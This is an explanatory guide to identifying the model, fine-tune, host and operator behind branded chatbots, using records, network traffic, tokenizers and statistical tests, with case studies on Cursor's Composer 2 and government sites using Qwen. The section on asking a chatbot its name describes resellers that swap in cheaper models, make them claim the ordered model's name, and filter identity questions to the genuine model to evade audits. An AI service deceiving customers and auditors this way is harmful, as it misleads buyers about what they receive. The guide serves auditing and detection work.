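# How to identify the AI model, fine-tune and operator behind a consumer chatbot

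## The parts behind a branded chatbot and what it means to identify them

A consumer chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language and that a company offers to the public under a brand name. Its answers come from a large language model, which is software trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training such a model from scratch is expensive, so many companies adapt a model that a laboratory has already trained and put their own name on the product. In that case, the operator, whose brand is on the screen, is a different company from the developer that trained the model. A third company, the host, may own the computers that run it.

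*AdaptPrint* (2026), a paper on recognising models by their answers, describes two usual arrangements. The service either runs a model on its own machines or passes each message to another company's model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Both arrangements look the same to the user, who types in a box and reads a reply.

### One message through the product

Suppose that Hollis, an invented seed merchant, offers a gardening chatbot called Fern, and that a customer asks it why tomato leaves curl.

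The app sends the question to Hollis's server, along with whatever the phone or browser transmits automatically, such as an internet address. Hollis decides how much of this to pass on. According to *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?*, a help page for DuckDuckGo's real chatbot service, the search company removes the user's internet address, so requests appear to the model companies to come from DuckDuckGo.

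Hollis's server then puts hidden instructions, called the system prompt, in front of the question. Fern's system prompt instructs the model to call itself Fern, keep to gardening and recommend Hollis's seeds. The operator can also add facts about the user. DuckDuckGo explains that Duck.ai adds the user's nearest city to the system prompt if they switch on a location setting.

Next, a router may choose among several models. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a test in which a sensitive conversation could move to another model for a single message (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that OpenAI withdrew a broader router from free users that December. The brand still covers several models, so "ChatGPT" on a screenshot does not identify the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, free users get GPT-5.6 Luna, while paying users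 who select GPT-6 get GPT-6 Sol at most settings and GPT-6 Astra at the highest. A subscriber on the $200 plan who uses up the weekly allowance for the highest setting drops automatically to a GPT-5.6 model.

The harness is the software that connects the model to everything else. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six jobs for the harness: turning raw feedback into something the model can use, assembling the text the model reads, controlling retries and stopping, carrying out actions, keeping memory, and enforcing permissions and budgets. Fern's harness might fetch a weather report and a planting guide and give both to the model. A harness can also call two models for one answer. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes a mode of Microsoft Copilot's research tool in which OpenAI's GPT writes a report and Anthropic's Claude revises it.

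Fern's model is based on Larch, a general model trained by Northlight, an invented laboratory. Northlight published Larch's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and a contractor called Tessel trained Larch further on answers by professional gardeners. Larch is the base model, and Tessel's version is a fine-tune. Cursor's coding model, Composer 2, is a real example of a branded model built on another company's base model. A hosting firm, Cumulo, runs Tessel's fine-tune on its computers. Duck.ai also uses models hosted by companies other than their developers. Tinfoil hosts OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 31B, and Microsoft's Azure cloud serves as a backup for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Fern's reply then goes back through the harness, perhaps through a filter that blocks some answers, and through Hollis's server to the app.

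### Base model, changes and operator

Answering "What is Fern?" means identifying its base model, what was added to that model, and its operator. The base model is Northlight's Larch. The additions are Tessel's extra training, Hollis's system prompt and the harness. The operator is Hollis.

Any of these answers can change while the others stay the same. Hollis could move Fern to another laboratory's model and keep its name, instructions and cheerful tone. A rival seed merchant could license the same fine-tune from Tessel and offer the same model under another brand. Evidence for one answer therefore doesn't establish the others. A reply of "I am Fern, made by Hollis" may only repeat the system prompt. A test that detects Larch from the chatbot's answers doesn't identify Tessel, and a company register that lists Hollis doesn't identify Larch. The EU's AI Act divides the roles differently,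 with categories such as provider and deployer.

The changes can greatly affect performance, though researchers have measured this mostly on agents, programs in which a model uses tools to work through a task in many steps. *How good is your harness?* statistically separated the effects of model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for agents, and found that choosing the best harness improved results about as much as choosing the best model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite results from SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairs to real software. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of its tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, while the six leading models were within 4.9 points of one another in the standard harness. That is a position paper, with examples chosen to support its argument, but a controlled comparison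 found gaps at least as wide. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, ran Qwen 3.6-flash in seven harnesses, and its success rate ranged from 38.5% to 62.8%.

Other experiments found that the harness mattered much less. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three harnesses on a repaired version of the same software test. Two models' scores varied by less than two points between harnesses, and the third's by 7.5. Across all runs, the harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success and the model 2.7%. Most scores were above 90%, though, so a better harness had little room to raise them. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) found that success rates differed by at most eight points between harnesses, while the tokens used per solved task differed up to fortyfold. Much of the disagreement between experiments seems to come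 from the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely the rankings of models agreed across harnesses, where a value near 1 means close agreement, and got 0.852 on one benchmark and 0.151 on another (the low figure is imprecise). In any case, an investigator should be slow to infer a chatbot's model from how capable it seems.

### Identification and verification

Identification means finding out which model is answering, without starting from a claim about what it is. Verification tests a specific claim, such as Cumulo's statement to Hollis that it runs Tessel's fine-tune, by comparing the chatbot with a known genuine copy of the claimed model, called the reference model.

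Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, set verification out as a statistical test. Write P_spec(y|x) for the probability that the named model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual(y|x) for the same probability at the service under test. The null hypothesis, which the auditor tries to overturn, is that

P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for all prompts x of the kind under study.

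A test that finds a difference between a chatbot and the model it is said to use doesn't show the cause. The operator may have substituted a cheaper model or added a system prompt to the right one. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) ran both comparison and identification tests on 96 endpoints, the network addresses at which models answer. Comparison with other hosts' copies of the same model marked 22 endpoints as different. For 18 of those 22, the identification test still chose the named model as the best match among 94 models.

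Identification also depends on the list of candidates. A closed-list method compares the suspect with a fixed set of models and picks the nearest. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, reached 98% accuracy with six base models and a few turns of ordinary conversation. Parikh had a harder task, with 94 candidates, and identified the right one 92.5% of the time from 40 one-word answers. Both figures assume that the true model is on the list. If Larch is missing, a closed-list method will still return a name, probably that of a related model. Parikh therefore left four endpoints unscored because their claimed models were not among the 94. An open-list method can answer "none of these", but it is less accurate. FLIPS, a method that Parikh cites, identified 96% of 237 model set-ups on a closed list and 90% on an open one.

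### What the investigator can see

What either kind of test can show depends on the investigator's access. Anyone can collect the text of a chatbot's answers, and a consumer app often provides nothing else. An investigator using Fern cannot remove Hollis's system prompt, but a developer who calls Larch through an API can usually send a prompt with nothing added.

Some APIs also return log-probabilities, which are the probabilities, on a log scale, that the model assigned to possible next tokens. They carry more information than the words alone, but many services withhold them. When Cai and colleagues compared APIs in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for the top 20 tokens, while Anthropic and Mistral returned none.

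Network traffic can contain a model's name. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, checked apps' settings pages and discussion forums, then searched the data passing through a Chrome browser for words such as "model" and "llm". A name found there is still a label that somebody typed, so it can be wrong or out of date. Labels conflict even within DuckDuckGo's help pages, where the privacy page lists GPT-6.2 Sol for the top plan and *What AI chat models are available?* lists GPT-5.6 Sol.

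An investigator who has the suspect model's weights can compare them directly with those of a candidate base model. Having only the candidate's weights helps less, though some methods depend on them. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) gives the example of TRAP, which uses those weights to construct its test prompts. Company records (contracts, invoices and server logs) are mostly unavailable without a company's cooperation or a legal order. For Fern, they are also the most likely place to find Tessel's name.

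### The statistics in one example

One invented test can illustrate the few standard measures used to report results in this field. When asked to name a bird, a model called Larch outputs "robin" half the time, and a cheaper model does so one time in ten. An auditor asks the same question ten times on a service that sells access to Larch and gets "robin" once.

A genuine Larch would give at most one robin in 11 out of 1,024 such trials, or about 1.1%. This is the p value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. If the auditor flags every service that gives at most one robin, they will wrongly flag an honest service 1.1% of the time, which is the false positive rate. They will flag a service that has switched to the cheaper model 74% of the time, which is the detection rate (statisticians call it power).

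Moving the cut-off improves one rate and worsens the other, so researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which does not depend on any cut-off. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen cheating service gives fewer robins than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half. Here it is 0.98; guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect test would give 1.

If 20 out of 1,000 services cheat, the auditor's rule would flag about 15 of them along with about 10 honest services, so about four in ten accusations would be false. A p value of 1.1% therefore does not mean there is a 1.1% chance that the service is innocent.

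White and colleagues also built a test of whether two conversations come from the same agent, which they define as the same base model with the same system prompt. The test's AUC rose from 0.77 with a single pair of conversations to 0.94 with 50 conversations per agent.

### Why the answer matters

Safety testers mostly query models through an API, while the public uses the chatbot product. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, gave identical prompts to the API and chatbot versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. Adding publicly circulated system prompts or changing the settings did not reliably close the gap. The companies do not disclose exactly which version answers in the app, so part of the gap could come from a different model. Pu, Chang and colleagues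 (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, found that health answers under the same model name, GPT-5.3, averaged 268 words through the API and 377 in ChatGPT, although the clinical content varied less than the form. Companies also update models without notice, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out, so a test result may describe a version that is no longer in use.

The host and the developer matter for privacy because a customer's words may reach them. DuckDuckGo's *Do any of these providers see my prompts?* says that providers need to see prompts to reply, though Tinfoil runs its models in sealed hardware that, according to DuckDuckGo, keeps even Tinfoil from reading them. Terms also differ between the companies within Duck.ai. Anthropic may keep chats where the law requires it or to combat misuse, while Tinfoil's entry lists no exceptions. Directions on Microsoft (2026) notes that data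 leaves Microsoft's Azure cloud when Claude answers inside Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Liability depends on which part caused the harm and who controlled it. Pu and colleagues mention a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored health answers to a user's religion and failed to urge immediate care for a pulmonary embolism. Such a failure could begin in the model's training, in stored memories or in hidden instructions, and its source affects who could have prevented it. In a product like Fern, those parts belong to different companies. Several sets of rules can also apply. Under DuckDuckGo's *Duck.ai Privacy Policy and Terms of Service*, each model company's usage policy governs its own model.

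Reporters who misidentify a model can also blame the wrong company. One endpoint in Parikh's audit offered Meta's Llama 4 Maverick but served Google's Gemma 4, so a journalist who quoted its answers as Llama's would have blamed Meta for the output of Google's model.

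## Reading the public record and the product's own traffic

An investigator can learn a good deal without the operator's cooperation from what companies have published and from the data a product sends to the investigator's own computer. Both can vanish within hours of a story breaking, so it is best to save everything before interpreting it.

### Finding the operator

The terms of service are a good place to start because they usually name the legal entity the user is contracting with, which often has a different name from the brand. For example, SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cursor launches programming-optimized Composer 2 model* (2026) gives the legal name of Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, as Anysphere Inc.

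The privacy policy usually identifies the company responsible for personal data, and sometimes the companies that receive it. Firms that sell to businesses often publish a list of subprocessors, the outside companies that handle customers' data for them. If Hollis's list included Cumulo, Cumulo would be a candidate for Fern's host. An entry for OpenAI would not establish that Fern runs on an OpenAI model, since Hollis might use OpenAI only to transcribe speech or sort support tickets.

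App stores list a seller for each app, and company registers list a company's address, officers and filings. China's public filing lists also link some AI services to the companies behind them. Records that agree are stronger evidence than any single record. If the company number in Fern's terms is registered to Hollis, and Hollis is also the seller in the app store, it is fairly certain that Hollis is the operator. If the seller is Tessel, the investigator still has to find out whether Tessel runs the service or only uploaded the app.

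| Record | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | The entity that contracts with the user | Old names can survive a sale; the entity can differ by country |
| Privacy policy | The company responsible for personal data | "Service providers" often stands in for names |
| Subprocessor list | Companies that may receive customers' data | It may cover only the business version, or features unrelated to the chatbot |
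| App-store seller | The account that published the app | The account may belong to a contractor or an imitator |
| Company register | The entity's existence, officers and address | Filings lag behind events and rarely mention products |

For each record, the investigator should save the full page with its address, the date and the country from which they viewed it. They should also submit the page to a public archive such as the Wayback Machine, which keeps a dated copy that the investigator cannot edit. Older archived copies can help show when a new subprocessor first appeared. If it appeared in the same week as a change in the chatbot's behaviour, that is a lead worth following.

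### Finding the model in pages and traffic

Some operators name the base model in a launch post or the documentation. This is strong evidence for the version described, but it goes out of date when the operator changes models, and companies edit old posts. A post that doesn't name a base model shows very little.

Any visitor can read a website's page source, the code it sends to the browser. A model's name may appear there in a menu label or a setting, though the name may be left over from a trial. Screenshots are weaker evidence because anyone can edit a page's text in their own browser before taking one.

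Browsers also have a panel that lists every request a page sends and every response it receives. For a desktop or phone app, an investigator can use a debugging proxy, a program that relays and records the app's traffic. The traffic is normally encrypted, so the investigator first sets the device to trust the proxy. Some apps detect this and refuse to connect. The law and the operator's terms may also limit what an investigator can inspect.

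Fern's app sends the question to Hollis's server, which then sends a request to Cumulo. Even a complete recording of the traffic on the customer's phone misses that second request, so recordings of most products will probably contain no model name, whatever model they use.

Responses often contain a field labelled "model". It can hold a precise version name, but the operator's server can put any text there. Error messages are sometimes more revealing because operators give them less attention. An overloaded host may return an error containing its own name, and Hollis's server may pass that on unchanged. The word "openai" in an error may refer only to the format of OpenAI's API, which many hosts copy so that existing software will work with them.

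Browsers can export the whole list of requests as a file, which is much better evidence than a screenshot of one request. The file may contain login details, so the investigator should keep the original private and share a copy with those details removed. A cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the original, lets others check later that nobody has altered it. The hash cannot show that the recording was genuine, so a second person should soon repeat the capture on another machine.

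### Comparing tokenizers

A tokenizer is the part of a model's software that cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. Labs build different tokenizers, so the same sentence may become 19 tokens for one model and 24 for another. A fine-tune normally keeps its base model's tokenizer, because the model has learned what each number stands for and changing the numbers would garble its input.

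Many APIs report how many tokens a message used, since customers pay by the token. The reported number includes the system prompt and other hidden text, which the investigator cannot see. If the hidden text stays the same, the count for a message x is

N(x) = c + t(x),

where t(x) is the number of tokens in the message and c is the number in everything else. Subtracting the counts for two messages removes c:

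N(x₁) − N(x₂) = t(x₁) − t(x₂).

Suppose that Hollis also offers Fern through an API, which returns token counts of 412 and 431 for two messages. Larch's published tokenizer splits the same messages into 30 and 49 tokens. Both pairs differ by 19, and both messages imply 382 hidden tokens. A rival model's tokenizer gives 27 and 41, which differ by only 14, so it doesn't fit. One match could be luck, so the investigator would repeat the comparison with text that tokenizers tend to split differently, such as rare words, long numbers, computer code and several writing systems. The method fails if the harness adds different material to each message, such as search results, or if the operator reports false counts.

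An exact match over many varied messages is good evidence of a model's family. It is weaker evidence of the specific version, because a lab may use one tokenizer for several releases. The match could also be misleading about the family, because another lab could adopt a published tokenizer for a model it trains from scratch.

Average token length is a much poorer guide. In a footnote to *Introducing Composer 2*, the launch post for its coding model, Cursor described Composer's tokens as similar in size to those of GPT models and Anthropic's as about 15% smaller. Composer was not built on an OpenAI model, but a reader might have guessed from the footnote that it was.

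### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. Its post credited the improvement over earlier versions to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining gives an existing model more of the broad, next-token training it began with, so the phrase implied a base model, but neither the original post nor a later version linking to the technical report names one. Cursor had not been open about the first Composer's origin either. According to *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* (2026), a blog analysis, its head of research, Sasha Rush, was asked directly where that model came from and answered by discussing reinforcement learning. KrASIA's *Coding tools Cursor and Windsurf found using Chinese AI in latest releases* had nevertheless described Cursor and its rival Windsurf as relying on Chinese models.

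A developer who posts as Fynn found the base of Composer 2 within hours. As VentureBeat reported, Fynn ran Cursor's traffic through a debugging proxy and saw this identifier in an outgoing request:

`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

"Anysphere" is Cursor's legal name. The hosting company Fireworks AI names models in the same pattern, with "p" for the decimal point, so "kimi-k2p5" is Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. "Rl" stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *The Base Model Controversy* guesses that "0317" is likely a date and "s515" likely a training step. "Fast" fits the quicker variant that Cursor sold as the default.

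As labels go, this one was strong evidence. An engineer had apparently written it for internal use, with no reason to mislead anyone, and the account name tied it to Cursor. But Cursor soon blocked the method, which left doubters little time to repeat Fynn's test. The label also omitted the continued pretraining that Cursor had announced in its own post, as did Fynn's conclusion that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL".

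The tokenizer provided separate evidence. Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining, reported that Composer 2's tokenizer was identical to Kimi's. *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, a personal blog post by cozypet, quotes Du as concluding that the model was "almost certainly the result of further fine-tuning of our model". The tokenizer match alone was also consistent with an earlier Kimi model or a new model that borrowed Kimi's tokenizer, but the match and the identifier together made both unlikely.

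Du also asked why Cursor was not respecting the licence, and two colleagues wrote that Cursor had no authorisation. All three later deleted their posts. On 20 March, Moonshot's official account contradicted them in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Moonshot congratulated Cursor, called Kimi K2.5 the foundation of Composer 2, and said that Cursor used it through Fireworks under "an authorized commercial partnership". Moonshot's staff were well placed to recognise their own tokenizer, but they may not have known about a contract made through another company. *The Base Model Controversy* adds that Moonshot edited its statement, that the first version is no longer visible, and that the phrase about a partnership does not reveal the legal arrangement.

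Cursor also confirmed the base model. Aman Sanger, one of its founders, called leaving Kimi out of the launch post "a miss". Lee Robinson, a vice president, put the base's share at about a quarter, but news outlets disagreed about what it was a share of. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported a quarter of the compute used to train the final model, and VentureBeat also wrote of total compute. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reported a quarter of the pretraining, with Cursor doing the rest through fine-tuning and continued training. The compute version is more plausible, partly because fine-tuning is not pretraining and could not make up the rest of it. It would mean that Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had. Cursor started with all of Kimi's weights and then adjusted them, so the figure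 does not mean that only a quarter of the model came from Kimi.

The accounts also differ on who made the discovery. The Decoder credits Kimi employees, while VentureBeat credits Fynn. According to cozypet, Du posted after Fynn, which supports VentureBeat's account.

Cursor published the details later that month in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). According to the report, Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 after testing candidate models on coding knowledge, keeping track of a program's state, and predicting Cursor's own code. It then trained the model further on a large body of data, mostly code, before using reinforcement learning on programming tasks in a copy of Cursor's harness. This training raised the score on CursorBench, the company's internal test, from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2.

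Fireworks helped train the model by running it on tasks during reinforcement learning, while Cursor's training system updated the weights. After each step, Cursor uploaded the changes to shared storage, and the machines at Fireworks rebuilt the model from them. Moonshot's statement and the identifier in live traffic suggest that Fireworks also served the model to customers at launch. So Moonshot developed the base, Cursor made the fine-tune and operated the product, and Fireworks was the host. None of these accounts describes customers' code going to Moonshot.

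Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, states that the model started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) as Composer 2. Composer 2.5 differed mainly in its training, which used 25 times as many synthetic tasks and a new method that gave the model written hints at the point where it had gone wrong. An investigator who found the Kimi tokenizer in both versions would have identified the base correctly but learned nothing about these changes.

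Future versions of Composer may not be based on Kimi. In the same post, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that SpaceX obtained the right in April to buy Cursor for $60 billion. A future Composer could therefore have a different base model and owner, and evidence from March 2026 would not identify either.

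### Licences that require a notice

Some open-weight licences require companies to display the base model's name. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, anyone who offers a product containing Llama must prominently display "Built with Llama". The notice can be on a related website, in the user interface, in a blog post, on an about page or in the product documentation, so an investigator should check all five places before concluding that it is missing.

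Mitchell (2024), in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, found that Meta had shortened the notice from "Built with Meta Llama 3" to "Built with Llama". The licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 use the same shorter wording, so readers can't tell from the notice which version a product uses.

Llama's licence also requires companies that use Llama or its outputs to train a model, and then make that model available, to begin the model's name with "Llama". A name such as "Llama-Fern" might therefore belong to a fine-tune of Llama's weights or to a separate model trained on Llama's outputs. A test on the weights could distinguish the two.

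Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K2 requires a product to display "Kimi K2" prominently in its user interface only if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. *The Base Model Controversy* describes the same thresholds for K2.5, with "Kimi K2.5" as the name to display, and puts Cursor's annual revenue at around $2 billion. That is about $167 million a month, over eight times the revenue threshold, but Composer 2's interface had no such notice.

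That gap does not prove a breach, because Cursor obtained Kimi through Fireworks, and a separate agreement may have replaced the public terms. The clause is also unclear. In *A new kind of badgeware license*, a message to a mailing list on open-source licences, Duan (2025) asked whether using Kimi only to clean training data would fall under it, what a "derivative work" of a model is, and how to count monthly users when the licence allows sublicensing. A product might therefore carry the notice because Kimi cleaned its training data, even if it never runs Kimi. Other products could lawfully run Kimi without a notice.

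Terms also change between releases. Moonshot revised its licence when it released Kimi K3 in July 2026 (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so the K2 clause can't be assumed to apply to the newer model. Other laboratories require no visible notice. Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, released GLM-5 under the standard MIT licence, so a company could build a chatbot on it without mentioning it on screen. A visible notice is therefore useful evidence, but its absence rules out very few models.

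### Qwen on the Federal Register's website

The Federal Register is the US government's daily publication of rules and proposed rules. In September 2026, Reuters found that its website had offered a search tool that used Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. *US government website used AI search tool from China* (2026), the Reuters story as published by AsiaOne, explains that visitors could use the tool to browse public comments on proposed regulations. The tool was available alongside other search options on Wednesday 16 September and disappeared that day, around the time posts about it appeared on social media. The discovery was awkward for the government because the FBI had accused Alibaba the week before of copying Anthropic's models.

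Reuters relied on screenshots and an archived copy of the site's source code. The archive mattered because the tool was gone by the time the story ran, and screenshots alone would have been easy to dispute. The Jerusalem Post's *US agency used Chinese AI model as Washington warns of tech threat* has almost the same text under a Reuters byline, so the two articles count as one source.

The operator was easier to find than in most commercial cases. Reuters reported that the National Archives runs the site. A notice on the site (Federal Register, 2025) refers to a partnership between "OFR", the Office of the Federal Register, which is part of the National Archives, and "GPO", the Government Publishing Office. An investigator could have asked either agency about the tool.

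Reuters could not establish when the tool had gone live, and neither the National Archives nor the White House responded to its questions. The story does not say which version of Qwen the tool used, whether anyone had trained it further, or who hosted it. The host mattered most for security. Senator Mark Warner said the risk depended on whether data had left the government's security boundary for systems that Alibaba controlled. Qwen's name in the source code could not show whether this had happened, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines.

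## Asking the chatbot what it is

A chatbot's answer to "What model are you?" is weak evidence of its identity, though people often post the answer as if it were conclusive. A language model predicts its own name as it predicts any other text, and its true origin is only one of the things that make a name likely.

### Where the name comes from

A model has no access to the record of its own deployment. When Cumulo starts Fern's model, a configuration file on the server specifies which weights to load, but the model receives only the tokens of the conversation. Unless somebody puts a name into those tokens, its answer about which model it is depends on its training.

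Developers can train a model to state its name. Northlight might include a few thousand training examples in which a user asks who is speaking and the answer is "I am Larch, made by Northlight". A correct reply is then a memorised fact, which can go out of date. Tessel's fine-tune would probably still answer "Larch" unless Tessel trained it to use another name, so a user could not tell from that reply whether the chatbot runs on the base model or a fine-tune. Version numbers are even less reliable because a laboratory may choose the release name after most of the training is over.

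If the developer's own examples are few, a model can pick up its answer from other text. The web contains many conversations with ChatGPT, posted by users or collected by researchers. WildChat, a public collection, holds a million of them and supplied test questions for *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026). A model trained on enough of this text may learn that an assistant answers "ChatGPT" when asked its name. This can happen even if the developer has no agreement with OpenAI and nobody set out to copy its models.

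Distillation can have the same effect more directly. A developer might put a million questions to a stronger model and train its own model on the answers. If some of those answers include the stronger model's name and nobody removes them, the new model learns to give that name too. The two models need not share any weights, which also complicates tests of lineage. An investigator therefore can't tell from a wrong name whether the developer distilled another company's model or just collected web pages carelessly.

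The system prompt can override all of this, as Hollis's does for Fern. A dishonest reseller can use a system prompt to make a cheap model answer with an expensive one's name. Other parts of the harness can also supply a name. If Fern searches the web before replying, it could repeat a blog post's false claim that it is a Gemini product.

### How often the name is wrong

Tian studied resellers that might switch customers to a cheaper model, and tried identity questions as one way to catch them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. Tian used DeepSeek's official API, so the wrong name came from the genuine model rather than a reseller's substitute.

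Tian also gave the substitute models a system prompt of the kind a reseller might write. Every substitute then gave the name of the model the customer had ordered. The substitutes included a smaller model from the same company (Claude Haiku 5.5 in place of Claude Sonnet 5.5) and models from unrelated developers, such as MiniMax M3. So a dishonest service can give the expected name every time, even though an honest one can get it wrong.

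Tian does not state how many conversations the 64% comes from. The margin of error would run from about 51% to 77% with 50 conversations, and from about 57% to 71% with 200. The figure also comes from one version of DeepSeek accessed through an API. DeepSeek's consumer app could do better if its system prompt supplied the correct name.

Tian calls identity self-reports "useless in either direction". That is right for a service that may be lying, but a little too strong for one that isn't. Suppose an investigator has narrowed an unbranded chatbot down to two equally likely candidates, an OpenAI model and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and knows that no system prompt supplies a name. Suppose also that the OpenAI model always calls itself ChatGPT. The reply "I am ChatGPT" then multiplies the odds in favour of OpenAI by

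P(reply | OpenAI) / P(reply | DeepSeek) = 1 / 0.64 ≈ 1.56.

A single answer of "ChatGPT" raises the probability of an OpenAI model from 50% to 61%, which is hardly enough to publish. Ten fresh conversations that all produced "ChatGPT" would be much stronger evidence, because DeepSeek would do that only about 1.2% of the time (0.64 to the tenth power). But if a system prompt dictates the name, both candidates give it every time, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and repeating the question adds no evidence. This is the case to assume with a consumer chatbot.

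Identity questions are also easy to detect. Tian trained a simple text classifier on 407 test questions of four kinds, 90 of them about identity, and several thousand ordinary user messages. The classifier recognised 98% of the test questions and wrongly flagged 1% of the ordinary messages. A reseller could use such a filter to send "What model are you?" to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one, so the customer would get a truthful answer from a model that handles almost none of their real work.

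Hiding the question inside a natural request cut the recognition rate to 46%. For example, an investigator might ask for help writing a letter that ends by crediting the software by name. This makes filtering harder, but it doesn't stop a system prompt from dictating the name.

### "I am Qwen" on America.gov

The White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions about federal services, on 29 September 2026. It draws on about 29,000 government websites. A screenshot attributed to the site shows the chatbot answering "I am Qwen". Less than two weeks earlier, a search tool that used Qwen had disappeared from the Federal Register's website. That made it plausible that another government site used Qwen, but it would also have made Qwen an obvious name for a prankster to choose.

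America.gov lists its operator as the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to federal agencies, according to *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026). The National Design Studio, a White House team, built the site.

Scribner found that the site "doesn't prominently identify" its models. This is equally consistent with Qwen and with every other model, so it doesn't support the screenshot.

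Joe Gebbia, the US chief design officer, said that Grok and Gemini power the site's AI features. Scribner attributes this to reports in the Wall Street Journal and on CNBC, and *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) also cites CNBC. These articles all rely on Gebbia, so they count as one source, though he is well placed to know.

Stan reports that Google separately confirmed its role in a blog post, and *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) links to a Google post when it calls the company a technology partner. Google had a commercial reason to advertise the work, but a false claim about such a prominent government site would have been risky. For the claim about Grok, Scribner and Stan both rely on Gebbia.

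Gebbia's statement, as reported in these articles, doesn't include version numbers or explain what each model does. His list of models may also be incomplete. The site accepts voice questions and refuses some topics, and an operator could use additional models to transcribe speech or screen messages. "Powered by Grok and Gemini" could be a fair description even if a small Qwen model did one of those jobs, though nothing in these reports suggests that one did.

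The screenshot is much weaker evidence than the official account. Neither Scribner's article nor the Associated Press's launch report mentions it, and an image alone cannot establish what the user typed before the visible part. Someone could have told the chatbot to answer "I am Qwen" and cropped out the instruction, or edited the text in their browser. Both are easy, so an investigator should first try to rule them out by asking for the whole conversation and, if possible, the exported network traffic.

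If the answer was genuine and unprompted, a Qwen model may have written it. Alternatively, Gemini or Grok may have given the wrong name, as DeepSeek does, or the harness may have passed the model a government page that mentioned Qwen. Tian's experiment cannot help to choose between these explanations because it included neither Gemini nor Grok. Without knowing how often those two models call themselves Qwen, nobody can calculate how unlikely the screenshot would be if the official account were true.

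The site's answers to other questions were unstable in its first two days. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the chatbot contradicted Trump about the 2020 election, then refused "political questions" while he was still speaking at the launch. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, got a refusal at about 9:15 the next morning, while a colleague in Arkansas was told that Joe Biden had won. Lotz was getting substantive answers again by the time the article appeared. Rephrasing the question sometimes changed the result too.

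David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal Office of Personnel Management, gave Lotz some harmless explanations. A borderline question might by chance get through one time and not the next, or Gemini and Grok might handle it differently. The site might also be repeating stored replies, which, according to the site, can be kept for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an AI evaluation foundation, said the operator's guardrails could also be shaping answers to suit the president or the president's party. The GSA did not immediately respond to questions about the guardrails, and the chatbot answered that it "cannot share or reconstruct internal instructions". Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right, and they would have the same difficulty explaining an unexpected answer about the chatbot's identity.

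Operators can also plant strange replies. Stan, citing TechCrunch, says that when a user types "play Minecraft", the America.gov chatbot recites a version of the poem that ends the game, with the player recast as a "constituent". Somebody evidently prepared that reply, so an odd answer from the chatbot may not come from the base model.

The evidence for Gemini's role is strong, the evidence for Grok's is one official's statement, and Qwen's role is unconfirmed. The origin of the words "I am Qwen" remains unexplained.

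### Using the answer as a lead or a measurement

A self-reported name is most useful when the operator had no reason to supply it. The answer "I am Fern" doesn't help identify the underlying model, but if Fern answered "I am Larch", an investigator would have a candidate to check. They could compare Fern's token counts with those from Larch's published tokenizer, search archived pages for Northlight's name, and ask Hollis directly. If those checks found nothing, the investigator should drop the lead, since Fern might run on another model whose training text included Larch's answers.

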